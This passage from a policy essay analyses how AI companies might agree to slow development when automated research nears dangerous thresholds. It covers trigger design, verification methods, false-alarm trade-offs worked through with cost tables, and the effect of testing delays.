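The Institute for Progress proposes an "if-then" form of pacing. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous and at what level. If a company exceeded that level, it would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research, defences against AI threats, or products based on existing models. The company would lose less this way than by leaving its chips idle, because they would still earn money or improve safety. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, when people lose less by holding back, they can cooperate with a less precise estimate of the threshold.

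An agreement would also have to specify which companies must slow down when the limit is reached. If each company must slow down only when it reaches the limit itself, the leader slows first and its rivals catch up, which gives the leader a strong reason to hide its progress. If every company must slow down as soon as one reaches the limit, the leader keeps its advantage, but its rivals have to slow down because of a measurement they may not be allowed to see. An independent assessor could announce that a company had reached the limit without saying which one, but in a race between a few companies the others would probably guess.

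What a slowdown achieves depends on the condition for lifting it. Anthropic's 14-day wait ends on schedule even if nobody has made the new model safer. Pachocki's limit would end when developers could monitor AI well enough, which would give them a reason to do the safety work. But if they found no better way to monitor AI, they would have to keep the limit indefinitely or weaken the condition. Requiring safety evidence before each step avoids the need to find the right trigger. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says structured safety documentation should be necessary before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

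Someone must then decide whether a company has met the condition. Currently, OpenAI's leaders decide for OpenAI, with advice from an internal group. OpenAI's blueprint would let CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could go ahead with the release. Under the Institute for Progress's plan, exceeding a limit would lead the government and companies to consider a response. Both proposals leave room for judgement when a measurement is wrong. They also leave each company unsure whether its rivals would have to slow down, which weakens its own reason to do so.

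Within one country, the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce a limit. The Institute for Progress thinks an agreement between governments would at present need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns. It describes several less intrusive methods, none of them mature:

- Meters on a data centre's power supply could indicate what kind of work its chips are doing.
- Secure hardware in the chips could confirm how a company uses them.
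- Inspectors could rerun a small random sample of a company's computing jobs without seeing sensitive data.
- A trusted AI could examine confidential records, report only whether the company had complied, and then have its memory erased.

If 5 percent of a company's jobs broke the agreement, and each check on such a job exposed it, 60 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one violation. But the checks would miss undeclared data centres, so governments would still need intelligence agencies to look for them. The Institute for Progress cites an optimistic count that barely 50 people in the world work on these verification methods.

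### False alarms and missed alarms

Suppose the companies agree on a disaster threshold but disagree about how likely it is to be near. If they slow down, they lose 5 in total and prevent the disaster if the threshold is near. If they race on towards a near threshold, they lose 100. They have a test with two settings. The sensitive setting raises the alarm in 90 percent of cases when the threshold is near and in 30 percent when it is far. The strict setting raises it in 60 percent of cases when the threshold is near and in 5 percent when it is far.

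| Rule | Expected cost if the threshold has a 10% chance of being near | Expected cost if the chance is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Never slow down | 10 | 2 |
| Slow down after a sensitive alarm | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Slow down after a strict alarm | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Always slow down | 5 | 5 |

A company that thinks the chance is 10 percent should want the sensitive setting, and one that thinks it is 2 percent should want the strict one, even if they agree about the costs and the quality of the test. With better measurements, companies would still need to agree on how worried to be before seeing the results.

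At 10 percent, three out of four alarms from the sensitive setting are false, even though that setting has the lowest overall losses. Companies that have slowed down for several false alarms may ignore the next one. If the hazard is rising, ignoring it is a mistake, because the next alarm is more likely to be real than the earlier ones were.

A company that bears only part of the damage also has less reason to respond to an alarm. If it would lose 20 in a disaster and 5 from a slowdown, it should slow down only when the chance that the threshold is near exceeds 25 percent. A sensitive alarm raises the estimated chance from 10 percent to exactly 25, so the company gains nothing by slowing down. A strict alarm raises it to 57 percent, which is enough to justify slowing down, but misses four in ten cases where the threshold is near. Penalties for ignoring a sensitive alarm could change the company's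 decision.

### Delays in testing

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model the use of tests to track dangerous AI capabilities over time and trigger a policy when danger passes a set level. Testing can fail in their model because of biased estimates of the danger or a long delay before anyone notices that AI has crossed the level. They attribute these failures partly to uncertainty about how capabilities develop and partly to competition between laboratories.

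The delay matters more as research speeds up. The next table shows the longest possible delay between crossing a level and deciding to act, and how long the progress made during that delay would have taken at the old speed.

| Tests | Time to analyse results and decide | Longest delay | Progress if research is 2 times as fast | If 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 2 months | 14 months | 28 months' worth | 70 months' worth |
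| Every 3 months | 2 months | 5 months | 10 months' worth | 25 months' worth |
| Every month | 2 weeks | 1.5 months | 3 months' worth | 7.5 months' worth |

To stop in time, developers must set the trigger below the dangerous level by at least as much progress as they could make before acting. If they test yearly and progress has doubled in speed, that margin is more than two years of progress at the old rate, so many slowdowns would begin long before they were needed. Monthly tests would cut the margin to three months. Testing more often therefore reduces false alarms as well as missed ones, because developers can get closer to the dangerous level before slowing down.

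A margin based on the current speed of research could still be too small if research sped up between two tests because a model had crossed the self-improvement threshold. Companies could reduce this risk by testing each new model before using it for research, as well as on fixed dates. Testing more often would not correct for biased tests, such as a set that measured only engineering when the missing ability was research judgement.
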